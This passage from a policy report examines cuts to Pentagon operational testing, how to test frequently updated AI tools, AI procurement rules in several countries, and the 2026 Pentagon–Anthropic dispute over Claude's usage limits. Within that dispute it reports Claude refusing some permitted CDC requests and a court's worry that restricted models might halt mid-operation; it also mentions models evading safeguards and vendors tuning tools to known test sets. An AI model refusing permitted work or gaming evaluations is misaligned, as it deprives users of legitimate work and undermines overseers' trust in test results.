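The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table shows it is the number after them.) Some programmes came off the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, but others were removed because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four, counting the posts DOT&E regained.

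Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped work by the contractor that managed the data. They said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Their office had just lost most of its posts when they gave this warning, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault DOT&E would otherwise have caught. Such a case would be hard to find because the fault would not have been documented.

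Operational test oversight is thinnest on the Pentagon's fast-track route for five-year programmes. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, Military Times reported, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch more of them. The law does not expressly include these programmes in DOT&E's remit. DOT&E staff fear that the services could choose the fast route partly to avoid operational tests, but they did not say that any service had done so.

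Outsiders can also see fewer test results now. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that DOT&E had taken all its public reports off its website. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth said the reports were unclassified and asked him to restore them. POGO (2026), an advocacy group, has put copies online. A state agency or allied government considering the same system could once read the Pentagon's assessment on DOT&E's website, but may now have to rely on POGO's copies or the vendor's account.

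### The case for less separate testing

Hegseth argued that much of DOT&E's work was redundant because the services already test their own weapons. The order would save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, and get weapons to troops sooner. In a speech that November, Hegseth said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

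DOT&E's figures offer this argument some support. In fiscal year 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and rejected one, which could mean that the services usually plan good tests without its help. But it often attached conditions to its approval, such as testing every feature that the service meant to use. The services may also write better plans because they know that DOT&E will read them. A second opinion is bound to look redundant when both testers agree, but Congress wanted one because a service that has pushed for a weapon is badly placed to judge it.

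The department has not published evidence that would settle the matter. As of May 2026, it had not given Congress a justification for the reorganisation or the analysis of its effects that Congress had requested. The annual saving is roughly the price of three F-35s. If DOT&E's lost staff would have prevented even one moderately bad purchase every few years, the cuts could cost more than they save.

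The case for changing how testing works is stronger. DOT&E itself wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between vendor, developmental and operational tests. It argues that faults are much cheaper to fix early, and that testers waste time repeating what someone has already measured.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) gives similar advice, drawn from how leading companies develop products. It recommends involving testers in planning from the start, testing in short, repeated cycles, getting user feedback throughout, and giving testers access to the vendor's "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the system. GAO reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that any had adopted these practices. At one Air Force test centre, officials said testers had traditionally not shared their findings with a programme until the final report was signed,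 so engineers kept working on a design that testers already knew was faulty. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO also notes that tests that delay a programme have often exposed optimistic assumptions made at its start.

Merging the phases puts some of the testers' independence at risk. A tester who has spent three years helping to shape a system may become attached to it, and the vendor chooses the conditions of its own trials. An agency can limit the danger by using early data mainly to find faults and to decide what to test most thoroughly at the end. It could also refuse to count a vendor's trial toward the final verdict unless an independent tester had approved the plan beforehand and watched the trial.

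### Software that changes every month

A final test makes sense for a missile because its design stays much the same for years. If a vendor updates its AI model every month and a full operational test takes three months, the test results will always describe a version that is no longer in use. Continuous testing, in which each new version goes through a shorter set of checks, seems the natural solution.

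GCCS-J, a Pentagon command system that shows commanders where friendly and enemy forces are, receives frequent updates, and each site chooses when to install them. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, therefore dropped its plan for a single large follow-up report and now monitors smaller tests at individual sites, where real users work with real data. This seems sensible, but much of the testing takes place after the update is in use. Tests of whether the system can withstand a cyberattack slipped into 2026 because the command due to host them was unavailable.

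The tools of US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations on computer networks, are a more worrying case. Their main components change constantly and on different schedules. DOT&E reports that the services' testers cannot keep up and that the services continue to field new features with insufficient testing. Nobody ran an operational test of the components working together in fiscal year 2025. Giving up a single slow test may therefore mean that no proper test happens. Frequent small releases make it easy to assume that each change is too minor to matter.

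Part of the work can be automated. The benefits agency could keep a set of claims with known answers and run every new version on it before the version goes live. The set should include many cases that have caused trouble before. If an update made the tool misjudge a fifth of claims from people with two part-time jobs, a group of 30 such claims would produce at least one error 99.9% of the time. These checks are well suited to catching the kind of fault that kept recurring in the F-35's software, where new versions broke features that used to work. They cannot find types of problem that nobody thought to include, and if the vendor sees the claims, it may tune the tool to them.

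Automated checks also miss changes in how people behave. After six months of good results, caseworkers may stop reading the claims that the tool approves, even though the software has hardly changed. Fraudsters also learn how to get claims past it. An agency can discover these changes only by repeating something like the original operational test, with ordinary staff, live claims and someone trying to cheat. It might repeat the test once a year, and sooner if the vendor replaces the underlying model or the agency gives the tool a new task.

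This combination can reasonably replace a single final test when the buyer can easily switch the software back to an earlier version. The agency might let the tool handle 1% of claims, then 10%, then all of them, with an independent test before each increase. An error at the first stage would affect at most 2,000 claims a year instead of 200,000. The vendor would have to pass each test to get more claims, and officials would have to decide each time whether to expand, which they never have to do if they only receive monthly results. The approach suits weapons much less well, because restoring the previous software does not undo a failed strike.

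## What do present rules require, and who decides that a system is reliable enough?

Whether an agency must test each version of an AI tool before giving it more work, such as more benefits claims, depends on the country, on whether the agency is civilian or military, and sometimes on whether an official has signed a waiver. The rules differ mainly on five points: testing before the award, test data the vendor cannot see, a check the system must pass before use, monitoring after updates, and a duty on the vendor to report faults. The main American, European, British and Australian rules set no maximum error rate and leave that number to an official, a vendor or a contract.

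### American civilian agencies

The main rules for US civilian agencies are two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers using AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. Agencies must follow them, but no one can sue under them, and they bind vendors only through contracts. Neither covers national security systems.

Under M-25-21, an agency must test high-impact AI before using it, in a way that reflects likely real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment, get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and have an official sign to accept the remaining risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor its performance. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring existing high-impact systems into line or stop using them. A tool that sends benefit claims straight to payment would very probably count as high-impact.

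These checks can come after the agency has signed the contract. M-25-22's provisions on testing before the award are mostly advisory, including the one on using data the vendor cannot access. The memo also asks agencies to seek contract terms that make it easier to change vendors, and notice before a vendor adds new AI features. With such notice, GSA might have known in advance about the unrequested chatbot in its building-maintenance software.

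The memoranda do not specify how large a test must be. An agency could test 473 recent claims or only 50 and argue in either case that it had complied.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the required practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, and must tell OMB. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the person who can excuse a system from testing has a reason to want it in use. No outside body approves the system. OMB collects reports and GAO audits some purchases, but as noted earlier, more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the information that agencies were supposed to report.

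### Newer rules on truthfulness and data

A July 2025 presidential order against what it called "woke AI" comes closer to a rule about accuracy. Under it, language models bought by federal agencies "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts and shall acknowledge uncertainty. OMB issued agencies instructions for carrying out the order that December. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo on how to comply, which the Pentagon sent its own buyers on 20 October 2026.

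Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording of the memo's templates to the risk of its purchase. Buyers must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether a model complies, though according to the memo, a reseller will usually have less information than the model's developer.

No language model is always truthful, so in practice the rule must mean "truthful enough", but the order sets no threshold. Agencies can decide based on the vendor's documents, without running a test. The rule could still help, because an agency that has to ask about truthfulness could ask for an error rate and the number of questions used to measure it.

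GSA has written a contract clause for AI and narrowed its scope in a later draft. The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant to cover all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it set requirements for performance standards and for managing changes to a system, and would have overridden vendors' own terms. After objections from industry, GSA issued a new draft in June. According to PilieroMazza, another law firm, this version applied only where a language model would process government data, but its requirements for the vendors it covered were more detailed. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) listed the new draft's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

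GSA issued the final clause at the start of October as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from its regulations before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A clause in a signed contract binds the vendor, so it has more force than a memorandum. But a vendor can protect an agency's data perfectly and still sort the agency's claims wrongly.

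### What Congress has passed, and what it has only proposed

Congress has set some requirements in statute, which the Pentagon cannot change on its own as it can its memos. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) notes that both armed services committees included teams to assess AI models in their versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act that became law in December 2025 requires such a team. It gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to adopt a common framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The framework is due almost two years after the Pentagon signed its four frontier AI agreements, and the act does not stop the department from buying models in the meantime.

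The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy sets a stricter rule for weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. It calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That makes it harder to say which systems need the review.

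In October 2026 the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large AI vendors report problems to the Pentagon. The bill, which is not law, would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and seven days to report a material weakness or worrying behaviour in a model. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

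Regular certificates would create dated evidence of what a vendor knew, which investigators of past software failures have often lacked. But the seven days begin when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a vendor that doesn't want to report could take a long time to decide whether it is. ICL Pathway similarly argued that Horizon's accounting fault was only of medium severity.

The effect of the $100 million threshold would depend on whether officials count a contract's ceiling or the amount obligated. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million but an obligation of about $2 million, so it would qualify only by the first measure. The bill is mainly about security, so it would cover a model that evaded its safeguards but might not cover one that summarised 5% of intelligence reports wrongly.

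### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act is a statute that puts duties directly on vendors. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The vendor of such a system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, state its accuracy in the instructions, and monitor it after sale. The vendor must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The public body must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, register it, and assign trained staff to oversee it.

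The Act still leaves it mainly to the vendor to decide whether a system is reliable enough. The vendor chooses the accuracy threshold and, for a benefits tool, also carries out the formal compliance assessment, without an outside laboratory. A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the vendor planned and documented the change in advance. For exceptional reasons, such as public security, a national authority can let a system onto the market before it is assessed, but only for a limited time.

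These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Systems already on the market that are meant for public authorities have until August 2030. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

European buyers can set requirements by contract before those dates. A group of public buyers backed by the European Commission has published model contract clauses, with one version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and the parties fill in the required accuracy in an annex. A benefits agency could put its 473-claim test there, but it would gain little from the clauses if it wrote only a vague promise.

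Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its guidance on buying AI is mostly advice. However, a general law, the Procurement Act 2023, usually requires an authority that signs a contract worth more than £5 million to set at least three performance indicators and publish the supplier's results every year. One indicator could be an error rate measured on a random sample of claims. But the authority could instead choose speed, uptime and the number of staff trained, and never publish how often the tool was wrong. It can also skip the indicators if it decides that they would not suit the contract.

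The Ministry of Defence has firmer rules in its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in November 2024. Staff must test AI systems and manage their risks throughout each system's life, and must get approval from more senior people for riskier projects. Each main part of the Ministry has a senior officer who is accountable for responsible AI. Suppliers have to follow the directive only where their contracts require it, and the Ministry judges its own compliance.

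Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses on matters such as testing, monitoring and record-keeping. Buyers can adapt them or leave them out.

| Rule | Test before award | Data the vendor cannot see | Check before use | Monitoring after updates | Vendor must report faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda, high-impact AI | Advised | Advised | Required | Required | Only if the contract says so |
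| Pentagon memo, October 2026 | Vendor's documents | No | No separate check | If the buyer adds terms | If the buyer adds terms |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill (not law) | No | No | No | Certificate every 90 days | Yes, mainly on security |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI | By the vendor, before sale | No | Required | Required | Serious incidents |
| UK Ministry of Defence directive | Not specifically | Not specifically | Required | Required | Only if the contract says so |
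| EU and Australian model clauses | If the buyer asks | If the buyer asks | If the parties agree | If the parties agree | If the parties agree |

The rules also differ in who can set them aside and who would notice.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can waive or weaken it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda | Agencies | The agency's chief AI officer | OMB, from agencies' own reports; GAO, occasionally |
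| Pentagon memo, October 2026 | Pentagon buyers | Each component can tailor the wording | The buyer, from the vendor's documents |
| Pentagon directive on autonomy | The Pentagon | The deputy defence secretary | Senior officials; Congress hears of waivers |
| EU AI Act | Vendors and users, from December 2027 | A national authority, temporarily | National authorities |
| UK Ministry of Defence directive | The Ministry's staff | The Ministry | The Ministry |
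| Model clauses | Whoever signs them | The buyer and vendor | Whoever the contract names |

The fault described earlier, in which the tool wrongly sorts a fifth of the claims from people with two part-time jobs, would affect about 800 claims a year. Under the OMB memoranda, the agency ought to find it through monitoring, but the vendor would not have to report it unless the contract said so. Under the AI Act, the vendor would have to report it if it were a serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a few days' delay to a payment might not qualify. A contract that required the vendor to report any type of claim with an error rate above 5% would clearly cover the fault, and an agency can write one without new legislation.

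### A vendor that called its own model unready

Most of these rules are meant for vendors that overstate what their systems can do. In 2026, however, the Pentagon was in a dispute with a vendor that refused to sell its model for a use the vendor considered unsafe. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed account of events.

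In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses", the wording that the January 2026 strategy required in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic defended the surveillance limit partly by arguing that AI had made possible things that existing law was not written to address. It based the weapons limit on reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon's Emil Michael by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei said the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

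Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses within three days, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

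Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows things about its model's failures that a buyer does not, and that buyers usually complain when vendors withhold such information. Anthropic disclosed this limit before any accident, even though the customer wanted to buy more. It wrote the limit into the contract and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Stating what a product can reliably do, as a crane maker does with a load rating, is not an attempt to control the customer's operations.

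But a crane's rating is based on published tests. In the court's account of the emails, Anthropic cited its training and testing of Claude but gave no error rate for any weapon. "Autonomous weapons" also range from guns that shoot down incoming missiles to drones that hunt for people. A model could be reliable enough for some of these uses and much too unreliable for others.

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, unlike a company, answers for the use of force. Commanders often have to choose between bad options. They might reasonably accept a system that is wrong 5% of the time if the alternative is wrong more often or puts more soldiers in danger, and only the military can make that comparison. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration, emphasizes uncertainty, arguing that a vendor whose product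 is critical to a mission should not keep control over lawful military uses of it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, and no commander could depend on such a call during an attack.

The government could also cite a real case of unwanted refusals. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

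The weakness in the Pentagon's position is that a lawful use can still be unreliable. Its claim settles who decides but leaves open what evidence the decision should be based on. The 2023 directive requires realistic tests, but the office that oversees the department's operational testing had just lost most of its staff.

An independent test could have narrowed the disagreement, and the Pentagon had some of the means to run one. According to the court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already evaluate each new Claude model before it is approved for operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those evaluations. Michael had justified the designation partly by warning of hidden biases and of "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The court noted that nothing in the official record explained why the Pentagon's tests would miss such problems. It also found that Anthropic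 cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model is still subject to drift, as are other vendors' models.

### Two courts and two meanings of "reliable"

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

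On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require bad intent, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling treats openly stated licence terms like sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, arguing that a contractor that enforces its limits openly and honestly is not the kind of risk the law was written for, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

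The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic had used "reliable" to mean that a model makes few serious mistakes, whereas the court was asking whether the model would do what the military told it to. A system can meet either standard and fail the other. For example, a weapon that always obeys but often picks the wrong target would fail Anthropic's standard, which is the one that matters most to bystanders.

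At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had also raised the unpredictability of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind. If unpredictability were reason enough, it would apply equally to the companies whose models replaced Claude, and the government's only reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

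Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Both Anthropic rulings concern the Pentagon's power to exclude a vendor, and neither settles whether Claude or a rival could run an autonomous weapon reliably.

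The dispute may make other vendors less willing to admit weaknesses. In the earlier example, reporting a fault had an expected cost of $14 million, and the vendor kept quiet unless its chance of being caught was above 28%. If reporting also carried a 10% chance of a blacklisting that cost the vendor $200 million in other business, the expected cost would rise to $34 million and that threshold to 68%. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars.

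But the Pentagon objected to a binding restriction, not to a warning. A vendor could tell the department that its model makes too many mistakes for a task and still let the department decide whether to use it. The Pentagon's objection may therefore do little to discourage vendors from reporting ordinary faults, provided they believe it will treat warnings differently from restrictions.

### What it cost to leave

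Agencies that had built Claude more deeply into their systems took longer to stop using it. The government's personnel office immediately blocked access, as did GSA, which suspended Anthropic's models on USAi. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Staff at these agencies mostly lost access to a chatbot.

The military had a harder job because other companies had built Claude into systems that soldiers and analysts relied on. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reported that the work on Maven and other Palantir systems moved months before the deadline, but Michael estimated that about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved by 10 September. The department reportedly finished about a month late, despite orders from the president and the defence secretary.

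Michael's estimate covers only how much work had moved, not the money spent, the time staff lost or any change in accuracy. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. But he was defending a decision he had helped to make, and neither speed nor popularity shows that a model's answers are correct. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

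A forced change of vendor can also commit an agency to a new system before it has been shown to be reliable. Once the Pentagon had set a date for removing Claude, it needed replacements by then, whether or not anyone had finished testing them for each job. It may have tested them thoroughly, but an official who found a serious fault in a replacement in August would have had to choose between reporting it and meeting the deadline.

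Keeping a second model ready, as Michael now recommends, costs money because the agency has to license it, test it and train some staff to use it. A benefits agency could spend less by setting aside 473 recent claims, having senior caseworkers work out the right answers in advance, and not letting any vendor see them. If it had to leave its vendor, it could then test a replacement within days.
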